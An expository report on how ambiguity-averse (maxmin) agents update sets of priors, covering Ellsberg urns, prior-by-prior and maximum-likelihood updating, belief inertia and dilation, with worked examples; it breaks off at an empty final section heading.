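# Sticky beliefs: why an ambiguity-averse agent's preferences may not change after new information

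## What it means for a preference not to move after news

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, when the result of each option depends on facts they do not know. The standard account describes a Bayesian agent, who assigns one probability to every such fact, prefers the option with the highest expected utility, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. This account fits poorly under ambiguity, when the agent cannot confidently assign one probability to an event because the evidence is thin, unreliable, or conflicting. Many people avoid ambiguous bets, and economists often model such ambiguity-averse agents with a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

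An ambiguity-averse agent may learn something clearly relevant to a bet, process it without error, and still value the bet exactly as before. Whether this odd-looking response is a defect depends on its cause, and it can have several different causes.

### Acts, events and news

Most of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who set out the standard account in 1954. A state of the world specifies every fact that matters to the decision. An event is a collection of states, such as all the states in which it rains tomorrow. An act is an option, described by what it gives the agent in each state. A bet on rain, for example, is the act that gives a prize in the rainy states and nothing in the others. Payoffs below are in units of utility, so a prize of 10 is worth 10 to the agent and the arithmetic needs no separate adjustment for attitudes to risk.

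Bayes' rule gives the new probability of an event B once the agent learns that an event A occurred:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

The agent assigns probability zero to every state in which A fails and scales up the other probabilities until they sum to one. For example, a Bayesian might think that a ball is equally likely to be black, red or yellow. A bet that pays 10 on black then has an expected utility of 10/3. After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, black and red each have probability 1/2, and the bet's expected utility rises to 5.

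A conditional preference is the agent's ranking of acts after learning that an event occurred. *Conservative Updating* (Kovach 2021) gives the agent one such ranking for every event it might learn of, and treats the initial ranking as the case in which it has learned nothing. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) use the same notion in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* and deliberately assume no link between the rankings before and after the news. This is a useful starting point because Bayes' rule is only one proposal about that link, and others leave more of the old ranking in place.

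### The three-colour urn

The standard example of ambiguity comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which uses an urn of 90 balls, 30 of them red. This report follows Al-Najjar and Weinstein's version, which has 120 balls, 40 of them black. The other 80 are red or yellow, and the agent has no information about how many there are of each. Someone draws one ball at random. The agent compares four acts.

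| Act | Black | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on red | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Bet on black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Bet on red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Ellsberg's typical respondent prefers the bet on black to the bet on red, and the bet on red or yellow to the bet on black or yellow. The preferred bets are attractive because their chances of winning are known exactly. The chance is 1/3 for black and 2/3 for red or yellow, whereas the chance for red alone could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

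No single probability distribution fits both choices. If the agent maximises expected utility, preferring a bet on black to a bet on red means that P(black) is greater than P(red). Preferring a bet on red or yellow to a bet on black or yellow means that P(red) + P(yellow) is greater than P(black) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(red) greater than P(black), which contradicts the first choice. Risk aversion can't explain the choices either, because every bet pays either 10 or 0.

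Ellsberg put questions of this kind to colleagues, several of whom had helped build the theory that the answers violate. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the axioms. Howard Raiffa violated them and felt guilty about it. Savage, when Ellsberg last asked him, was among those who violated them and wanted to keep their choices after thinking them over. Ellsberg's questioning was informal and the bets were imaginary, and results from later experiments have been less uniform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the pattern as robust among many experimental subjects but by no means universal, and cites some experiments in which it is rarer than people usually think.

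Whether the choices are reasonable is a separate question. Ellsberg thought they could not be dismissed as irrational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think they are a mistake. They argue that people are right to be wary of bets in ordinary life, where the person offering one may have rigged the odds, but that they carry this habit into the laboratory, where nobody can rig anything. If they are right, an account of updating built on these choices starts from an error, even if it handles new information well.

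### A set of priors and its worst case

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, took the choices at face value. Their agent has too little information to form one prior, that is, one probability distribution held before the news. So the agent considers a set of priors, meaning all the distributions worth taking seriously, and judges each bet by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it. For the urn, the set C contains every distribution with P(black) = 1/3, P(red) = p and P(yellow) = 2/3 − p, where p runs from 0 to 2/3. The rule, maxmin expected utility, values an act f at

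V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

where u is the agent's utility and E_P is the expectation calculated with the distribution P. The agent chooses the act with the highest V.

The bet on black has an expected utility of 10/3 under every prior in the set, so its value is 10/3. The bet on red has an expected utility of 10p, which is lowest at p = 0, so its value is 0. The bet on black or yellow has an expected utility of 10(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 2/3, so its value is 10/3. The bet on red or yellow has an expected utility of 20/3 for every p, so its value is 20/3. The rule therefore ranks black above red, and red or yellow above black or yellow, which are the usual choices.

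The minimum falls at p = 0 for one act and at p = 2/3 for another, so the maxmin agent has no single belief about how many balls are red. This is how the rule avoids the contradiction. An agent who believed that the urn had no red balls would value the bet on black or yellow at the full 10 and prefer it to the bet on red or yellow.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the formula from conditions on preferences, two of which are central. Certainty independence says that mixing two acts with the same sure payoff, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking. The ordinary theory requires this for mixtures with any third act. Uncertainty aversion says that if the agent is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. The urn shows why an agent might want the mixture. The bets on red and on yellow are worth 0 each, but a half-and-half mixture of them pays 5 on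 red and 5 on yellow, which is worth 10/3 under every prior because the unknown split no longer matters. The theorem also implies that, unless the agent is indifferent among all acts, the preferences determine a unique closed and convex set C (one that includes its boundary and every mixture of its members).

Ellsberg proposed a milder rule, which takes a weighted average of an act's worst-case value and its value under the agent's best single estimate, with more weight on the estimate when the agent is more confident in it. He objected that considering only the worst case would ignore probability judgments for which the agent has evidence. I find no quick answer to this objection in the static case, and it is stronger once news arrives, because under maxmin expected utility news can shift many priors without changing an act's minimum expected utility.

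### Three things that can stay the same

In this report, a sticky preference is a ranking of acts that stays the same after relevant news that would change a comparable Bayesian's ranking or values. People who say that "nothing changed" after the news may mean the agent's set of probabilities, the value of a particular act, or the ranking of two or more acts. Any of these can change while another stays the same.

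In an example from Kovach, an agent's set of beliefs changes after a signal, but the value of a bet does not. The bet pays x if an event R occurs. The agent entertains two priors and all mixtures of them, and every one gives R a probability of 0.6. The two priors disagree about a signal the agent will see. Under one, the favourable signal is real evidence, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of R to 0.8. Under the other, the signal is noise, and the probability stays at 0.6. Suppose the favourable signal arrives and the agent updates prior by prior, applying Bayes' rule to every prior and keeping all the results. The agent's probability for R was 0.6 and now ranges from 0.6 to 0.8, but the worst-case value of the bet is still 0.6x.

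If the alternative to the bet is a sure 0.65x, both the maxmin agent and a Bayesian who splits belief evenly between the two priors take the sure payment before the signal. After the signal, the Bayesian puts the probability of R at 0.7 and switches to the bet, while the maxmin agent stays with the sure payment, so its preference is sticky. But a Bayesian who was certain that the signal is noise would not have switched either, so calling the preference sticky presupposes a view about which Bayesian is the fair comparison. The stickiness is also one-sided, since after the unfavourable signal the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and the worst-case value falls to 0.4x.

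The value of a bet can also change while its ranking stays the same. Ellsberg asked people to choose between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and an urn with 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. He then supposed that they had drawn a small sample from the unknown urn, such as one ball of each colour. The pattern of choices stayed much the same, though people would pay somewhat more than before to draw from the unknown urn. They would still pay much less for it than for the other one. His rule reproduces the effect for the three-colour urn. If the prize is worth 6 and a sample raises the weight on the best estimate from 1/4 to 3/4, the value of the ambiguous bet on one colour rises from 0.5 to 1.5. That is still less than the value of the bet on the colour with the known share, which is 2 throughout.

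A preference can also stay the same after news when there is no ambiguity. In another of Kovach's examples, a Bayesian with a single prior gives R a probability of 5/8, and a favourable signal raises it to 4/5. This agent prefers betting on R to betting against it both before and after the signal. Weak news in the other direction need not change the ranking either. If a signal has probability 0.55 when R is false and 0.45 when R is true, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of R from 5/8 to about 0.58, and R is still the better bet. Only stronger contrary evidence reverses the choice, like the unfavourable signal in Kovach's example, which lowers the probability of R to 1/3. When the choice stays the same, an observer who sees only that choice cannot tell the Bayesian from somebody who ignored the news. The observer could tell them apart by the price each puts on the bet. For a prize of 10,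 the Bayesian's value for the bet goes from 6.25 to 8 after the favourable signal and to about 5.8 after the weak contrary one.

We can infer more from an unchanged ranking when it covers more acts. The value of an act is the sure payment that the agent finds equally good, so if the act keeps its place against every sure payment, its value has not changed. If every act keeps its value, Gilboa and Schmeidler's uniqueness result implies that the set of priors (closed and convex, as before) has not changed either. If the ranking covers only two bets, it can stay the same under many different changes to the set of priors.

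The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the common practice of summarising a set of priors by the range of probabilities it gives to one event leaves information out. In the urn, the range is 0 to 2/3 for red and the same for yellow, but these ranges do not record that the two probabilities must add up to exactly 2/3. Someone who had only the ranges might add the two minimums and price the bet on red or yellow at 0, when its price is 20/3 under every prior in the set. The range for one hypothesis can therefore stay the same even though the set has changed. Prior-by-prior updating always changes the set if the news rules out something that had a positive probability under at least one prior, since every updated prior gives the learned event a probability of 1.

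### Where the names come from

The term "sticky beliefs" is Kovach's. *Conservative Updating* was earlier titled *Sticky Beliefs: A Characterization of Conservative Updating*, and it developed from a chapter of Kovach's thesis, *Essays in Behavioral Decision Theory* (2015). The thesis defines a decision maker with sticky beliefs as one who updates less than a Bayesian would. Formally, the new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and its Bayesian update. In most of this work the agent has a single probability and need not be averse to ambiguity. The later paper covers sets of priors in an extension, and a different chapter of the thesis covers them with a different rule.

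Sticky beliefs and sticky preferences can therefore occur separately. The maxmin agent who turned down the bet for a sure 0.65x had fully updated every prior by Bayes' rule, so its beliefs were not sticky in Kovach's sense. Conversely, an agent whose beliefs move only halfway to the Bayesian answer may still change its choice. The word "conservative" also needs care, because Ellsberg used it in 1961 to mean cautious about payoffs, not slow to learn. He applied it to people who favour acts whose expected value varies little across the reasonable distributions, often the familiar course of action.

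*Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) is about what an agent thinks there is to learn. Epstein and Schneider regard the Bayesian as implausibly ambitious in complicated environments. Their agent can go on preferring an urn with known odds after a short sample from an ambiguous one, because a few draws do not settle much. If a new administrator refills part of the ambiguous urn every period, in a way the agent does not understand, the preference can last no matter how large the sample grows. Neither case involves attachment to an old belief. Epstein also wrote, without Schneider, about agents who are biased towards their priors, and Kovach's thesis discusses that work as a forerunner, which may be why the two ideas are easy to confuse.

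Anyone explaining an unchanged preference should therefore find out why it didn't change before judging it. The agent may have updated every prior correctly and still have the same worst case. Or the agent may doubt the source, think that past draws carry little information about the next one, or be reluctant to give up an old opinion. The observed choice can be the same in all these cases. A doubt about the source can be checked against the source's record. Reluctance to give up an opinion is a bias on most accounts. An unchanged worst case raises Ellsberg's question of whether the worst case deserves so much weight.

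## Updating every prior and finding where nothing moves

The most direct way to update a set of priors is to do to each of them what a Bayesian does to one. This is prior-by-prior updating, which economists also call full Bayesian updating and statisticians call the generalized Bayes rule. When the agent learns that an event E occurred, it drops any prior that gave E probability zero, since Bayes' rule has no answer there. The other priors, once updated, form a new set C_E, and the agent applies the maxmin rule to that set:

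C_E = {P(· given E) : P in C and P(E) > 0}

V(f given E) = min over Q in C_E of E_Q[u(f)]

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes updating every prior as the standard assumption about how sets of probabilities change with evidence. This method needs only Bayes' rule and the maxmin formula, but it can leave an act's value unchanged.

### Learning that the ball is not yellow

Take again the urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow. Someone draws a ball and truthfully reports that it is not yellow. A prior with P(red) = p gave this event a probability of 1/3 + p, so Bayes' rule yields

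P(black given not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + p)

P(red given not yellow) = p / (1/3 + p)

As p rises from 0 to 2/3, the updated probability of black falls from 1 to 1/3 and that of red rises from 0 to 2/3. The report therefore widens black's probability from exactly 1/3 to the range [1/3, 1], while red's range remains [0, 2/3]. The table compares the maxmin agent with a Bayesian who started with equal thirds.

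| Act | Maxmin value before | Maxmin value after | Bayesian value before | Bayesian value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 10/3 | 10/3 | 10/3 | 5 |
| Bet on red | 0 | 0 | 10/3 | 5 |
| Bet on black or yellow | 10/3 | 10/3 | 20/3 | 5 |
| Bet on red or yellow | 20/3 | 0 | 20/3 | 5 |

The report leaves three of the maxmin agent's four values unchanged. Offered a choice between a sure 4 and the bet on black, the agent takes the sure payment both before and after the report, while the Bayesian switches to the bet. The fourth value, for the bet on red or yellow, falls. This reverses the agent's ranking of the last two bets, which is a problem for an agent who plans ahead.

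The values of the bets on black and red stay the same for different reasons. The worst prior for the bet on red has p = 0, meaning there are no red balls. Under this prior, "not yellow" had a probability of only 1/3, the lowest of any prior in the set, but the update keeps the prior, and the bet is still worthless under it. The worst prior for the bet on black has p = 2/3, meaning there are no yellow balls. "Not yellow" already had a probability of 1 under this prior, so the report changes nothing. A rule that discarded priors that fit the report badly would therefore raise the value of red but not change the value of black.

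The Bayesian can arrive at equal thirds by splitting belief evenly between the two extreme urns, the one without red balls and the one without yellow balls. "Not yellow" was three times as likely with the second urn, so the Bayesian's weights move from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/4 and 3/4, and the probability of red becomes 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. If the weights had stayed even, the probability of red would have stayed at 1/3, so the whole rise in the value of red comes from shifting weight between hypotheses. A maxmin agent has no weights on its priors, so a prior that fits the evidence badly still counts fully unless it gave the evidence a probability of zero.

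A formula that Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2012), in *When Is Ambiguity Attitude Constant?*, use for updating makes it possible to predict such cases. Write L for the lowest and U for the highest probability that any prior gives an event. For the urn, and for many other sets,

L(A given E) = L(A and E) / [L(A and E) + U(E without A)]

This gives (1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3) = 1/3 for black and 0 for red, as before. If the news rules out no part of A, a bet on A can keep its value only if L(A) is zero or some prior both gives A its lowest probability and made the news certain in advance. Neither condition holds if the agent knows that the urn contains at least 20 red and at least 20 yellow balls. The news "not yellow" then raises the value of the bet on black from 10/3 to 4 and the value of the bet on red from 5/3 to 10/3. The agent still prefers black to red, but its valuations now reflect the news.

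### Pires's axioms

An agent could avoid these results by adopting some other set of probabilities after the news, and the maxmin theory alone does not forbid this. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires 2002) identifies the condition that rules it out. Pires starts with a separate ranking of acts for each event E that the agent might learn. Six of the nine axioms apply Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions, including certainty independence and uncertainty aversion, to each ranking. Another, consequentialism, makes payoffs in states outside E irrelevant once the agent knows that E occurred. A further axiom keeps the agent's utilities the same whatever it learns. These eight axioms give the agent a set of probabilities for every event but do not restrict how the sets are related.

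The ninth axiom links the agent's preferences before and after the news. If the agent would be indifferent, given E, between an act f and a sure payoff y, then before the news it must be indifferent between y and a combined act that pays f if E occurs and y if it does not. In the urn, prior-by-prior updating makes the agent indifferent, given "not yellow", between the bet on black and a sure 10/3. The combined act pays 10 on black, 0 on red and 10/3 on yellow. Its expected utility is 10/3 + (10/3)(2/3 − p), which is lowest at p = 2/3, where it equals 10/3, as the axiom requires. If the agent instead valued black at 5 after the news, as the Bayesian does, the combined act would pay 10, 0 and 5, and the axiom would fail because the act's worst-case expected utility would still be 10/3, not 5.

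Pires proved that the ninth axiom holds whenever the agent updates prior by prior. Conversely, if every prior gives E a positive probability, an agent who satisfies all nine axioms must update prior by prior. If some priors give E probability zero, the axioms require the new set to contain all the Bayesian updates but allow it to contain other distributions too. Someone who thinks the bets on black and red should move therefore has to reject the ninth axiom, the maxmin rule, or the set of priors, and can't object that the agent misused Bayes' rule.

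The ninth axiom is hard to assess by intuition alone because it concerns only comparisons with sure payoffs, yet it is enough to retain every badly fitting prior. Pires concedes that the rule can be called extreme for this reason. The defence is that an agent with maxmin preferences is likely to be cautious, and would not reject a distribution without being sure that it is false. This is plausible as psychology but weaker as a justification, because caution about payoffs differs from reluctance to give up a hypothesis. An agent could stop regarding a hypothesis as credible after it has predicted badly, and still judge bets by their worst case over the remaining hypotheses.

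### A thousand heads

In the urn a single report left some values unmoved. With other sets of priors no amount of evidence moves them. Consider a coin of unknown bias and a set that contains one prior for every bias b strictly between 0 and 1. Each prior treats the tosses as independent, with the same probability b of heads every time. The probability of heads on the next toss therefore ranges over (0, 1), which means every number between 0 and 1 except the endpoints. The coin then lands heads a thousand times in a row. Under the prior with bias b,

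P(heads next given 1,000 heads) = b^1001 / b^1000 = b

No prior changes, so the range is still (0, 1), and a bet that pays 10 on heads is still worth 0. (No prior gives heads a probability of exactly 0, so this value is the limit of the expected utilities as the probability of heads approaches 0.) When the range of probabilities for a hypothesis is the same after the evidence as before, it is called belief inertia.

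The thousand heads had a probability of about 0.37 under a bias of 0.999 and about 10^−301 under a fair coin. As in the urn example, the agent's beliefs don't reflect this difference in how well the priors fit. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) describes the same failure with draws from an urn and proposes fixing it by adding higher-order confidences about which priors model the sampling better. This restores something like the Bayesian's weights.

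The range of probabilities for heads stays the same even though updating changes some of the priors in the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler's set is convex, so it includes mixtures of the fixed-bias priors, and updating does change these mixtures. For example, an even mixture of the biases 0.1 and 0.9 gives heads a probability of 0.5 at first and 0.82 after a single head. But updating a mixture always produces some mixture of the updated components, so the probability here stays between 0.1 and 0.9, which the two unmixed priors still give after updating.

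The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives inertia for a case with two rival hypotheses, H1 and H2, exactly one of which is true. The derivation is easiest to follow in odds, the probability of H1 divided by the probability of H2. By Bayes' rule,

odds after E = odds before E × P(E given H1) / P(E given H2)

Suppose the evidence is 100 times as likely under H1 as under the alternative. A prior probability of 0.5 for H1 rises to 0.99, and a prior of 0.001 rises to about 0.09. Every prior between 0 and 1 moves towards H1, most of them a long way. But if the agent's priors cover all odds from zero to infinity, multiplying them all by 100 gives the same range. If the priors had instead ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the same evidence would have moved the range to roughly 0.92 to 0.999. The agent can therefore learn in this example if it excludes extreme priors, though excluding them is not always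 enough in the case of a coin.

### How stubborn the priors may be

Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, studies a family of priors for coin tosses in which each member learns in a sensible way. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

P(heads next) = (h + λγ) / (n + λ)

Before any tosses, the probability of heads is γ, and λ measures how much evidence it takes to move that probability. The formula works as if the agent had already seen λ tosses, a share γ of them heads. With γ = 1/2 and λ = 2, for example, eight heads in ten tosses raise the probability of heads from 0.5 to 9/12. As tosses accumulate, the updated probability under every prior of this kind approaches the coin's true chance of heads.

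A set containing all of these priors is nonetheless inert. After a thousand heads in a thousand tosses, the prior with γ = 0.01 and λ = 1,000,000 raises its probability of heads only to 0.011. Whatever the evidence, the set contains priors at every starting point between 0 and 1 whose λ is so large that they hardly move. Several philosophers have suggested removing the priors that start near 0 or 1, but Bradley, following Aron Vallinder, points out that this removes the wrong ones. If γ must lie between 0.4 and 0.6 while λ has no limit, the lowest probability of heads is still 0.4 after the thousand heads, and a bet of 10 on heads is still worth 4.

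The statistician Peter Walley's imprecise beta model puts a cap on λ instead and allows every starting point. With λ at most λ_max, the probability of heads after h heads in n tosses has these bounds:

lowest = h / (n + λ_max)

highest = (h + λ_max) / (n + λ_max)

With a cap of 2, eight heads in ten tosses narrow the range for the probability of heads from (0, 1) to between 8/12 and 10/12. The bet that pays 10 on heads, worth nothing before, is now worth 6.67, and the bet on tails is worth 1.67. The table compares this result with the others.

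| Priors in the set | Range for heads at first | After 8 heads in 10 | After 1,000 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fixed bias | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Every γ, no limit on λ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| γ from 0.4 to 0.6, no limit on λ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 1 |
| Every γ, λ at most 100 | 0 to 1 | 0.07 to 0.98 | 0.91 to 1 |
| Every γ, λ at most 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.67 to 0.83 | 0.998 to 1 |

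Whether the agent's preference eventually changes depends on the bound on its stubbornness. A fixed bias is the limiting case in which λ is infinite. In the row with a cap of 100, the agent seems almost unmoved after ten tosses but has clearly moved after a thousand. In a real case, if a preference has not changed after a little evidence, more evidence may show whether the agent is updating slowly or not at all.

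How to set the cap is less clear. Bradley treats it as a measure of how much epistemic risk an agent is willing to take, and doubts that there is one rationally correct cap. That seems right, but it means that two agents can see the same ten tosses, make no mistake, and change their values by very different amounts.

An agent with the capped set is also less ignorant than its initial range suggests. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) explains that in the imprecise Dirichlet model, which extends Walley's model to more than two outcomes, the agent is completely ignorant about the next outcome but has some opinions about the underlying chances. In the coin case, every prior in the set gives "one head and one tail in the next two tosses" a probability of at most 1/2. A fully vacuous set contains every probability distribution over sequences of tosses,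 so it has no such limit. It includes what Bradley calls anti-inductive priors, such as one that gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss and, after a head, 1/100 on the second. An agent who takes these priors seriously has no reason to expect the past to be a guide to the future.

*Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022) reports that Walley found another set of priors that allows learning. Each member mixes the same fixed prior about the unknown quantity with an arbitrary one, which has a small fixed weight. For the coin, suppose the fixed prior spreads belief evenly over all biases and has a weight of 0.9. The probability of heads then ranges from 0.45 to 0.55 at first and from about 0.90 to 0.96 after ten heads. Even if the arbitrary part would never change on its own, Bayes' rule shifts weight to the fixed prior when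 the fixed prior predicts the data better.

### When any answer widens the range

Belief inertia leaves the range of probabilities unchanged, while dilation widens it whichever signal arrives. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) discusses an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman that contains both. A great boxer fights a great wrestler, and the agent has no idea who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness to both events reports only whether they matched, where a match means either heads and a win for the boxer or tails and a win for the wrestler.

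Let each prior give the boxer some probability q of winning, independently of the coin, with q anywhere from 0 to 1. (Gong and Meng allow any dependence between coin and fight, which leads to the same ranges.) If the witness reports a match, then

P(heads given match) = (1/2)q / [(1/2)q + (1/2)(1 − q)] = q

If the witness reports a mismatch, the probability of heads is 1 − q. After either report, the probability of heads goes from exactly 1/2 to anything between 0 and 1, which is dilation. The boxer's probability of winning is q before and after either report, so its range stays at [0, 1], which is inertia. The value of a bet that pays 10 on heads falls from 5 to 0, while the value of the same bet on the boxer stays at 0. The wider range for black in the urn was not dilation, because the opposite report, "yellow", would have reduced the probability of black to exactly 0.

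The agent has still learned something from the witness. After a match, "heads or the wrestler wins" is certain, so a bet of 10 on it rises in value from 5 to 10. After a mismatch, the same bet is worth 0. The range for heads is [0, 1] in both cases, but the updated sets differ.

Dilation also occurs in medicine. Obradović and Ziegler (2026), in *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test*, consider a doctor who starts with one probability that a patient is ill and then uses a test whose error rates are uncertain. The test's sensitivity is the share of ill patients who test positive, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients who test negative. When the two add up to 1, the result carries no information. Obradović and Ziegler prove that the test causes dilation exactly when, as far as the doctor knows, the two might or might not add up to 1.

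Suppose the initial probability of illness is 0.3, and the test either has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 or is no better than a coin toss. After a positive result, the probability of illness is 0.66 if the test works and 0.3 if it does not. After a negative result, it is 0.05 if the test works and 0.3 if it does not. Kovach's signal had the same structure, since it might have been real evidence or noise, and the bet in that example kept its value only after the favourable signal. This kind of dilation can therefore produce a sticky preference, but only for signals that favour the bet.

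Under the maxmin rule, the information can leave the doctor worse off. Suppose a healthy patient's outcome is worth 10 without treatment and 6 with it, and an ill patient's is worth 0 without treatment and 4 with it. Without a test, the doctor's best choice is not to treat, which is worth 7. After a negative result, the doctor makes the same choice, with a worst case of 7. After a positive result, treatment is better, but its worst case is only about 4.7. Obradović and Ziegler show that, in general, updating on a dilating test never raises the maxmin doctor's value and lowers it after at least one result, so the doctor would rather not run the test if it costs anything.

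They also argue that such tests are in use, because researchers usually measure a test's accuracy against another imperfect test. Their main example is an influential study of chest scans for COVID-19, which estimated a sensitivity of 96.5 per cent relative to a laboratory test. The data were consistent with dilation but did not show that it occurred, because their statistical method starts from the hypothesis of dilation and tests whether the data rule it out.

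Even an agent with a confident best theory can be affected. Eichberger and colleagues study agents who hold one theory but give some weight to the possibility that it is wrong. The agent's confidence in the theory after an event depends on how probable the event was under that theory. Take a pessimistic agent who puts 90 per cent weight on a coin being fair and leaves the other 10 per cent for any distribution. At first the probability of heads ranges from 0.45 to 0.55. After ten tosses it ranges from about 0.004 to 0.996, whatever the results were. The observed sequence had a probability of only 1/1,024 under the theory, while the remaining 10 per cent may belong to a distribution under which that exact sequence was certain. In the version of Walley's model with ten heads, the arbitrary part was limited to distributions over the coin's bias, so it could not be fitted to every possible sequence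 in this way.

### Rules that cannot start from nothing

The boxer's unchanged chances are an instance of a general result. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, Gong and Meng prove that if the probability of a hypothesis A ranges from 0 to 1, and every prior gives the evidence B at least some fixed positive probability, then prior-by-prior updating leaves the range at 0 to 1. Some prior gives A probability 0, so it also gives "A and B" probability 0, and its updated probability for A is still 0. Another prior gives A probability 1 and stays at 1 by the same reasoning. Gong and Meng describe the rule as incapable of updating without prior information, however strong the data.

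They prove the same for the Geometric rule, which divides the lowest probability of "A and B" by the lowest probability of B. Dempster's rule, which divides the highest probability of "A and B" by the highest probability of B, can learn from a vacuous start. An agent who uses it gives the boxer a probability of exactly 1/2 whether told of a match or a mismatch, which raises the question of why it did not start at 1/2. In other examples, Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule both allow sure loss, meaning that every possible report moves the whole range in the same direction. Someone who knows this can sell the agent bets that together are certain to lose money. Prior-by-prior updating never allows sure loss, and its ranges are at least as wide as those of the other two rules. Gong and Meng observe that avoiding sure loss and learning from complete ignorance both look like basic requirements,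 but that none of the three rules meets both.

The theorem does not contradict the imprecise beta model, which allows learning from a starting range of (0, 1). The theorem applies only when the probabilities that the priors give the evidence share a positive lower bound. In the imprecise beta model, priors with γ close to 0 give any run that includes heads a probability close to 0, so there is no such bound. The condition is not necessary for inertia, because the set of fixed biases fails it for the same reason and is still inert, since tosses don't change any of its priors.

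Gong and Meng think that how troubling these results are depends on what the ranges mean. If a range is supposed to summarise what someone has inferred, it is disturbing to know in advance that it will widen. If its ends are the prices at which the agent would buy or sell a bet, a wider range only means that the agent declines more bets. Gong and Meng also trace part of the puzzle to the message "the coin and the fight matched", which is ambiguous. The witness may have happened to see a match, in which case the agent learns little about the boxer, or may somehow know that the coin decides the fight, in which case the boxer's chance of winning is 1/2. The agent has to settle which is meant before any rule can give a sensible answer.

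### Tracing an unmoved value to its prior

The first step in explaining why an act has kept its value is to find the prior that gives it the lowest expected utility, both before and after the news. This prior can differ between acts, and it can change over time for the same act. The next step is to check whether the prior from before the news is still in the set. Under prior-by-prior updating, it stays unless it gave the news a probability of zero. The last step is to check how much that prior changes in response to evidence, and whether the set contains others that give the act nearly as low an expected utility and change even less.

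The bet on red shows why the last step is needed. Suppose someone draws a red ball from the urn and puts it back. The agent drops the prior with no red balls, because under it this draw had a probability of zero. The worst case is now an urn with one red ball among the 120, so a bet on red for the next draw is worth 10/120, or about 0.08. If the next 99 draws are also red, the probability of the whole run under the one-red-ball prior is about 10^−208. That prior is still in the set, and under it the next draw still has a 1 in 120 chance of being red, so the bet is still worth about 0.08.

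## Dropping the priors that fit the evidence badly

After a hundred red draws in a row, an agent who updates prior by prior still considers it possible that the urn contains only one red ball. A statistician would have rejected that hypothesis long before. Several economists have proposed updating rules that also reject such hypotheses. The agent first discards the priors that made the evidence too improbable, then applies Bayes' rule to the rest. These rules change some, but not all, of the values that prior-by-prior updating leaves unchanged. In some cases, they preserve a preference that prior-by-prior updating would change.

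### Keeping only the best-fitting priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed the strictest of these rules, maximum-likelihood updating, in 1993. The agent keeps only the priors that gave the observed event E the highest probability,

C*(E) = {P in C : P(E) = max over Q in C of Q(E)}

and then updates them by Bayes' rule and applies the maxmin formula to the results.

In the three-colour urn, a prior with P(red) = p gave "not yellow" a probability of 1/3 + p. This is highest at p = 2/3, when there are no yellow balls. The agent keeps only that prior, so the probability of black is now 1/3 and that of red is 2/3.

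| Act | Value before | After, prior by prior | After, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 10/3 | 10/3 | 10/3 |
| Bet on red | 0 | 0 | 20/3 |
| Bet on black or yellow | 10/3 | 10/3 | 10/3 |
| Bet on red or yellow | 20/3 | 0 | 20/3 |

The agent preferred black to red before the report and now prefers red to black. Its ranking of the other two bets, which prior-by-prior updating reversed, stays the same. Once yellow is impossible, a bet on black pays the same as a bet on black or yellow, and likewise for red. The agent began by ranking the two pairs in opposite ways, so any rule that ignores the yellow state must change at least one of the rankings.

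Suppose that, given E, an agent is indifferent between an act f and a sure payoff y. Gilboa and Schmeidler's main axiom requires that, before the news, it was also indifferent between two plans that both pay the best possible prize if E does not occur, one giving f if E occurs and the other giving y. Pires's ninth axiom has the same form but pays y outside E instead of the best prize. In the urn the best prize is 10, so the agent now ranks bets on black and red as it previously ranked bets on "black or yellow" and "red or yellow". As Pires recounts, Gilboa and Schmeidler call this pessimistic, because the agent acts as if it would have won the best prize had E not occurred, and is disappointed that E did. This is an odd justification for the rule, whose main attraction is that evidence counts against priors that predicted it badly.

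The axiom also fails for some sets of priors, as Cheng (2019) points out in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*. For example, suppose the set contains all mixtures of three priors over three states: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). If the agent learns that the third state is false, it keeps only the uniform prior and values a bet that pays 1 in the first state the same as a sure 1/2. But beforehand, with a prize of 1 in the third state, the plan with the bet was worth 1/2 and the plan with the sure 1/2 was worth 2/3. Raising the prize in the third state to 2 makes both plans worth 1. Cheng proves that an agent with maxmin preferences updates by maximum likelihood exactly when the axiom holds for prizes that are good enough in this sense. How good they must be depends on the act and the event. Earlier axioms had covered only a narrower class of preferences.

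### Letting good predictors stay

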